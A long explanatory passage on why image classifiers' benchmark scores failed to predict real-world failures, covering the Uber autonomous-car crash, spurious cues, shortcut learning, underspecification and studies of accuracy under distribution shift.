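and calculating a velocity takes at least two positions. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 3.9 metres in 2.6 seconds, almost the width of a lane on that road. When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact and the software predicted no movement, its prediction was wrong by about that much.

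The software had another fault besides losing the earlier positions. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed "bicycle", yet the software still predicted that the object would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways.

The label "bicycle" was understandable, since she was pushing one. In the ImageNet competition, it would have counted as correct for any picture officially labeled "bicycle", whatever else the picture showed. But in the car, the label led the software to predict that she would move along the road when she was crossing it.

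Even the right label might not have solved the problem immediately. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because its design made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned these pedestrians no goal, so it had to predict from their movement alone whether they would cross, and it could do this only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

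A classifier with a low error rate can still change its labels often enough to cause this kind of trouble. Suppose it labels an object ten times a second and is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of ten correct labels in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of one-second periods, at least one label would be wrong, and a program that discards an object's earlier positions whenever the label changes would lose them. A test on separate pictures would measure only the 5% error rate.

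Real errors tend to come in runs, because an object looks much the same from one moment to the next. The label therefore changes less often than it would if errors were independent, but it stays wrong for longer. The error rate on single pictures doesn't determine how well the software can follow an object in either case. A program can reduce the damage by keeping the object's past positions when its label changes, since a person's movement across the road is the same whatever label the software gives them.

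### Too late to brake

The car still had room to stop while the software was switching between labels. It was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres a second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds.

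The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. It then took no action for one second, a delay Uber had built in so that the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, before the car braked hard. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, it could have slowed to about 17 mph before hitting her.

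Uber added the delay because it worried about false alarms. Real emergencies are rare, so even accurate software may brake more often for false alarms than for people. Gorillas are similarly rare in family photos, so nearly every "gorilla" label in a family's collection would be wrong. Needless hard braking is also dangerous. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of those 25.

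But delaying every emergency response lowered the risk to drivers behind the car while raising it for people in front. The delay could be safe only if the operator was watching the road.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but according to its records she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

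The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. On this account, the recognition failure was a known kind of risk in experimental software that the operator was there to handle.

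Uber had made that safeguard weaker than it needed to be. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. It could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. An operator who looks away 34% of the time will be looking away during about a third of software failures that happen at random moments.

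The NTSB listed three contributing causes at Uber: poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their inattention. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, as contributing causes.

Uber's software also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed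 for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. It also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving and put a second operator back in each car. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other kinds of unexpected road users.

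## Why good test scores did not reveal the failures

In most of these cases the test score was correct. It measured how often a classifier made mistakes on one kind of picture, with mistakes counted in one way. People used it to predict how the classifier would perform on other pictures and in other uses.

### What a held-out score estimates

Let P be the distribution that produced the test images. A test tries to measure the classifier's error rate over everything that P could produce:

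error under P = probability that f(x) ≠ y,

where x is a random image from P, y is its correct label and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it. The share of test images that the classifier gets wrong is an estimate of this probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For n independent test images,

probability of being off by more than t ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

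Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so t is 0.0061. With 95% confidence, the score is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true error under P. This assumes that nobody used the same images to choose the classifier, which is only roughly true because teams tuned their networks on them.

The guarantee holds whether a classifier uses the cow or only the grass, but it covers only new images from P. Let Q be the distribution of images the classifier receives in use. Q doesn't appear in the inequality, so a classifier with a 5% error rate under P could have almost any error rate under Q.

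To say more, a developer has to know how much P and Q differ. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, start from a classical limit:

|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ d(P, Q).

Here d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of labelled images. If 30% of the pictures in real use are of a kind that never occurs in the test set, and the rest are like the test pictures, the distance is 0.3 and accuracy can differ by up to 30 points. A network can identify almost perfectly which of two hospitals took an X-ray, so the distance between the hospitals can be close to 1, and the limit then allows a drop in accuracy of almost any size.

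### When the cue is more reliable than the object

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common labels. A cue, such as the background, matches the label in 95% of the images in both the training and test sets. The object itself is sometimes blurred or half hidden, so a model that uses only the object is right 85% of the time.

A model that relies on the cue scores 95% on the held-out test, while a model that recognizes the object itself scores 85%. Any developer who went by the score would choose the first model. In a place where the cue matches the label only half the time, that model's score drops to 50%, while the other still scores 85%.

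If the errors of the cue and the object are independent, combining them is no more accurate under P than using the cue alone. When they disagree, the cue, such as the grass behind the cows, favours its label by 19 to 1, while the object favours the other by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The most accurate classifier under P therefore follows the cue every time, and more training images from P would only add evidence for doing so.

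The total variation distance between the two situations is 0.45. The cue follower loses exactly that much accuracy, while the object reader loses none. So even a developer who knew P and Q perfectly could not predict how much accuracy a given model would lose without finding out which cue it used. The cue follower remains the better model as long as the cue agrees with the label more than 85% of the time in use.

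*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation close to this example, with colour as the cue and shape as the object. A shifted test reversed the link between colour and label. When colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training examples, an ordinary model had an accuracy close to 99% in training but 14% on the shifted test. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

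The simulation had the result built into its data, but *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with photographs. Strengthening the link between colour and label from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2%. On a test set without the link, a standard precision score for trucks fell by 21%.

In the worked example, the cue helps the model because the object is harder to read. But models can pick up a misleading cue even when the object alone would be enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) found that the usual training method could make simple classifiers rely on such a cue even on easy tasks, where one would expect them to ignore it.

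### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues offer a general theory of such failures that sorts the rules a network could learn into nested groups. Some rules fit the training images. Some of those also work on held-out images, while the others have merely memorised the training set. Only some of the rules that pass the held-out test still work when the conditions change, and the rest are shortcuts.

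On this theory, a network learns a shortcut only when the data contain one and the training process rewards using it. Larger datasets do not remove the shortcuts, because most cows in a billion web pictures are still on grass. Training rewards any feature that separates the labels, whether or not it is what people mean by the label. With the most common loss function, a network also tends to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works.

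The cue can also be part of the object. When a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin texture, standard networks label it "elephant", because texture was usually enough to tell animals apart in training. Networks also label some abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks do generalise to new kinds of picture, but in unintended ways.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* compares the misreading of good test scores to a mistake in animal research. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish colours that their eyes can barely detect, until the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint. The paper advises never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. In practice, this means testing the model without the information it is meant to use, as *Noise or Signal* did by removing the objects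 from ImageNet images.

The theory of shortcut learning explains failures better than it predicts them. It defines a shortcut by comparison with the intended rule, but Geirhos and colleagues accept that nobody can write down that rule for complex problems. Developers therefore can't list every shortcut to test for.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) recommends tests on data that clearly differ from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and cause trouble for most current models. Researchers learn little from a test that every model passes, but choosing tests for their difficulty means that the scores overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. One of the paper's examples, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong.

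### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

In the cue example, the most accurate rule under P is the wrong one for Q, so every well-trained model should fail in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that many failures have another cause. Several rules may do equally well on held-out images, so developers can't use the score to choose the one they want. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well.

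"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) uses an epidemic to show how models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how many people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

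For neural networks, the choice between equally good rules can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. A developer may therefore be able to tell the two causes apart by training the same network several times with different seeds and giving each copy a stress test, which probes one kind of behaviour. The copies should all fail to much the same degree if the data favour the wrong rule, but their results should differ if the procedure is underspecified.

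#### ImageNet

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, Big Transfer, which shared a first stage of training on about 300 million other images. These copies differed in the seed and starting values of their final training on ImageNet. The researchers stress-tested the copies on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial distortions and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

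| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Spread | Big Transfer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also did little to predict how well it would handle the distortions.

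The averages show a much larger effect, however, and it has little to do with the seed. The copies of ResNet-50 lost about 56 points on average when the pictures were pixelated, and the seed typically changed that loss by only two or three points. Underspecification is real in this experiment, but it explains a small part of the failure. (The ObjectNet row covers only 113 of ImageNet's labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the first row.)

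Two copies of ResNet-50 with nearly the same score gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their answers differed for 51% of ObjectNet pictures and 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase comes from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since two networks that are both wrong often give different wrong answers.

#### Retinas and skin

The medical experiments used ten copies of each network, which differed only in how the final stage of training began. For the network that detected diabetic eye disease, AUC varied more between copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 images from familiar cameras. The smaller sample was unlikely to be the whole reason (p = 0.007). Two of the copies predicted probabilities that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on each familiar camera,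 but one copy's probabilities matched much better than the other's on the new camera. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get good or bad results depending on which copy it had installed.

The other network classified skin conditions, and the accuracy of its copies seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall. To see whether chance could explain this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin type labels among the images and measured the variation again. The real variation was unusual only for skin type IV, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). They tested four skin types, so the probability of at least one result that extreme by luck is about 11% (1 − 0.97⁴). This is weak evidence, and they call it exploratory.

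#### Why the difference matters

Underspecification is the easier problem to fix. If equally accurate models differ in how they fail, a developer can test several of them and keep a good one without losing accuracy on the original test. When the cue predicts the label better than the object does, as in the worked example, a model that avoids the cue scores lower. D'Amour and colleagues place the surgical ink around melanomas in this second kind of problem, because the ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the picture.

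Newer models can face the same trade-off. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers further trained two vision-language models on questions where a familiar cue gives the wrong answer. As the share of these questions in the training set rose, the models did better on new ones, including those with other misleading cues. But they did worse on ordinary questions, which suggests that the cues had been helping them answer those.

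### Five things the score left out

A difference between P and Q is only one reason a test score can mislead. The error rate is a single average, draws every correct answer from a fixed list, counts each mistake equally and ignores what happens after the classifier gives its label. Each of these features hid some of the failures.

| Cause | Why the score missed it | Example | Test that would have shown it |
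|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cues | The cue predicted the label in the test images too | X-ray models that recognised the hospital | Change the cue in the same image, or test where it no longer predicts the label |
| Averaging | A small group has little weight in the total | Gender services that failed on darker-skinned women | Score each subgroup separately, with enough cases in each |
| Fixed label list | Every test picture showed something on the list | Phone photos that show nothing the classifier can name | Add such pictures and count how often the classifier names something anyway |
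| Unequal error costs | An insult counted the same as confusing two terriers | "Gorilla" as a label for a Black woman | List the most harmful mistakes and test pictures likely to cause them |
| Missing steps of the task | Scoring began with a usable picture and ended with a label | Eye screening in Thai clinics that refused a fifth of images | Try the whole system where people will use it |

D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests for the first two causes in the table: comparing results across subgroups, testing on a shifted distribution, or altering single images to check whether the answer changes. The other three causes can do harm even when the images in use follow the same distribution as the test images, so collecting more varied test images would not be enough to reveal them.

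A classifier can have a lower error rate than another and still do more harm, because the error rate counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one classifier mislabels 5% of pictures, and each mistake is trivial, with a harm of 1. Another, tested on the same distribution of pictures, mislabels 4%, including one picture in 10,000 that gets an offensive label with a harm of 1,000. The rest of its mistakes are trivial. The first classifier does an average harm of 0.05 per picture. The second does 0.0399 through trivial mistakes and 0.1 through offensive ones, or about 0.14 in total, which is nearly three times as much.

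*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues, using measurement theory, that a benchmark score supports a conclusion about a task only if the benchmark captures the essential parts of the task and the measure reflects performance in a meaningful way. It notes that giving each ImageNet photograph a single correct label was a practical compromise that made the benchmark a less faithful test of classification in general.

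Most of these tests were possible in 2015, but some were expensive. A trial of the whole system takes months and needs a working product, so a company seldom runs one to choose between 50 versions of a network. The benchmark score was popular partly because it cost almost nothing to compute.

### Better scores usually meant better results elsewhere

Test scores were still informative. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to deep networks, and compared their accuracy on held-out images with their accuracy on images from a different distribution. In most comparisons, the models that did better on the held-out images also did better on the other images, and the relationship was often very regular.

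The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy explained by a straight-line relationship with the held-out score. A value of 1 would mean a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small pictures with ten labels. The first two rows use newer test sets that researchers collected to resemble the originals.

| Held-out test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures, similar collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
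| ImageNet | New pictures, similar collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models without pretraining | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

A close fit does not mean that accuracy stayed the same. Miller and colleagues measured the line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In a simple mathematical model of a shift, they prove that

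Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation and k depends on how much closer together or more spread out the classes become. With k = 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on the held-out test gets about 87.5% on the shifted one, and a model with 99% gets about 94.8%. The second model is better in both places, but its error rate rises from 1% to more than 5%. This is how progress on a benchmark could be real while the scores still promised too much.

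The proof assumes that part of the shift has a random direction unrelated to what the classifier learned. If someone chooses the shift to hurt a particular model, the pattern can fail. A broken shortcut is closer to a shift chosen this way, because exactly what the model relies on has changed.

Special training methods have not clearly done better than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the best results from methods designed for data that differs from the training data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes earlier claims of improvement largely to inconsistent testing. It also reports that large performance gaps persist when the data changes naturally, even for methods that excel on artificial changes.

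### Where the relationship breaks down

The clearest exception in Miller's study was a task in which models had to detect breast cancer in tissue samples. The shifted test used samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on the held-out test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and neither did pretraining on ImageNet. Artificially varying the training images, for instance by altering their colours, reduced it.

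The held-out score was nearly useless to a hospital choosing among those models. Models are also most likely to learn shortcuts in this kind of setting, because every image from a hospital contains traces of that hospital's equipment.

In some cases, models with higher benchmark scores do worse on data from other sources. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in several real-world datasets. They point out that researchers usually keep only the models with the best held-out scores, which would discard the models that reveal the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features, both common in chest X-ray collections, can be enough to produce it.

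Passing one shifted test does not guarantee passing another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models on several shifted tests after removing the effect of their ordinary scores. Scores on two tests could rise and fall together for one model but move in opposite directions for another. The study did not use images, so it shows only that researchers cannot assume shifted tests will agree.

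Some researchers try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data instead of measuring it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods fail when subgroups carry strong spurious correlations, so they tend to fail when a warning would be most useful. The methods worked reasonably well on data split into subgroups without such correlations.

### Does ImageNet accuracy still predict anything?

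*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 modern models on nine ecology tasks, such as naming plants from dried specimens and animals from camera-trap pictures. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in the models' average ecology scores. Among models with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and ecology score was 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

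Stevens converts a rank correlation of 0.42 into a 30% chance that the better of two such models on ImageNet is the worse one on ecology. That figure is probably too low, because his conversion is exact only for a different measure of rank agreement. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance is about 36%.

Other features of the study make the result look worse than it is. Models that score above 75% on ImageNet have similar scores, and a correlation nearly always shrinks when it is measured over a narrow range. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65. Stevens kept the networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, whereas an ecologist could retrain the whole network.

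Among the best models of each family, SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet accuracy (88.9%) and the highest average on the ecology tasks (43.5). Among the lower-ranked models, a higher ImageNet score did not always come with a higher ecology score. BioCLIP 2, a model for biological images, had 80.0% on ImageNet and averaged 41.7 on ecology, while the general-purpose AIMv2 had 86.7% and averaged 36.9.

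Benchmarks may be a better guide to methods than to finished models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites a study of six well-known designs that had each beaten the ImageNet record. The designs showed similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on a different dataset, ImageNot. This fits Google's experience with photo search in 2013, but it does not show that a particular trained network will work on new pictures without retraining.

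All this research compares one dataset with another. It can help a developer choose between models, but none of it measures how often a product in use makes mistakes or how much harm those mistakes do.

### Fair comparisons with people

Another defence of the models is that their strange mistakes may not show what they know. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* borrows a distinction from psychology. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does in a given test. For example, babies stare longer at objects that float without support, which shows that they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

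Firestone argues that restrictions on machines can mislead researchers in the same way. Some networks label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the network has to choose from a list that doesn't include "striped pattern". When Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with a few labels to choose from, the participants picked the network's label more often than chance.

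Networks' reliance on texture over shape also depended on their training data. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer matched the object, the networks learned to use shape. They had always been able to learn this, but their earlier training had never required it. This is consistent with the theory of shortcut learning, and it means that a network's use of a shortcut isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

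The claim that networks had passed the human level on ImageNet underestimated human ability, because some of the main annotator's errors came from not knowing the label list well enough. *Eval Factsheets* still gives his accuracy of 94.9% as the ceiling for ImageNet, ten years after networks exceeded it. By contrast, Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often overestimate human ability when they judge machines.

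Firestone's argument matters for claims about how machines see, which he separates from the engineering question of how to build systems that work. A photo service that gives a user an insulting label does the same harm whether the cause is what the network learned or which labels its developers allowed. Knowing the cause can still help developers find a remedy. If the list of allowed labels is at fault, they can let the software give no answer, and if the training pictures are at fault, they can change the pictures.

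Some differences between people and networks remain even after a fair comparison. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks to decide whether two simple shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network did no better than guessing after a million. These networks were of the kind that set the ImageNet records of 2015, so the result does not show what later designs can do.
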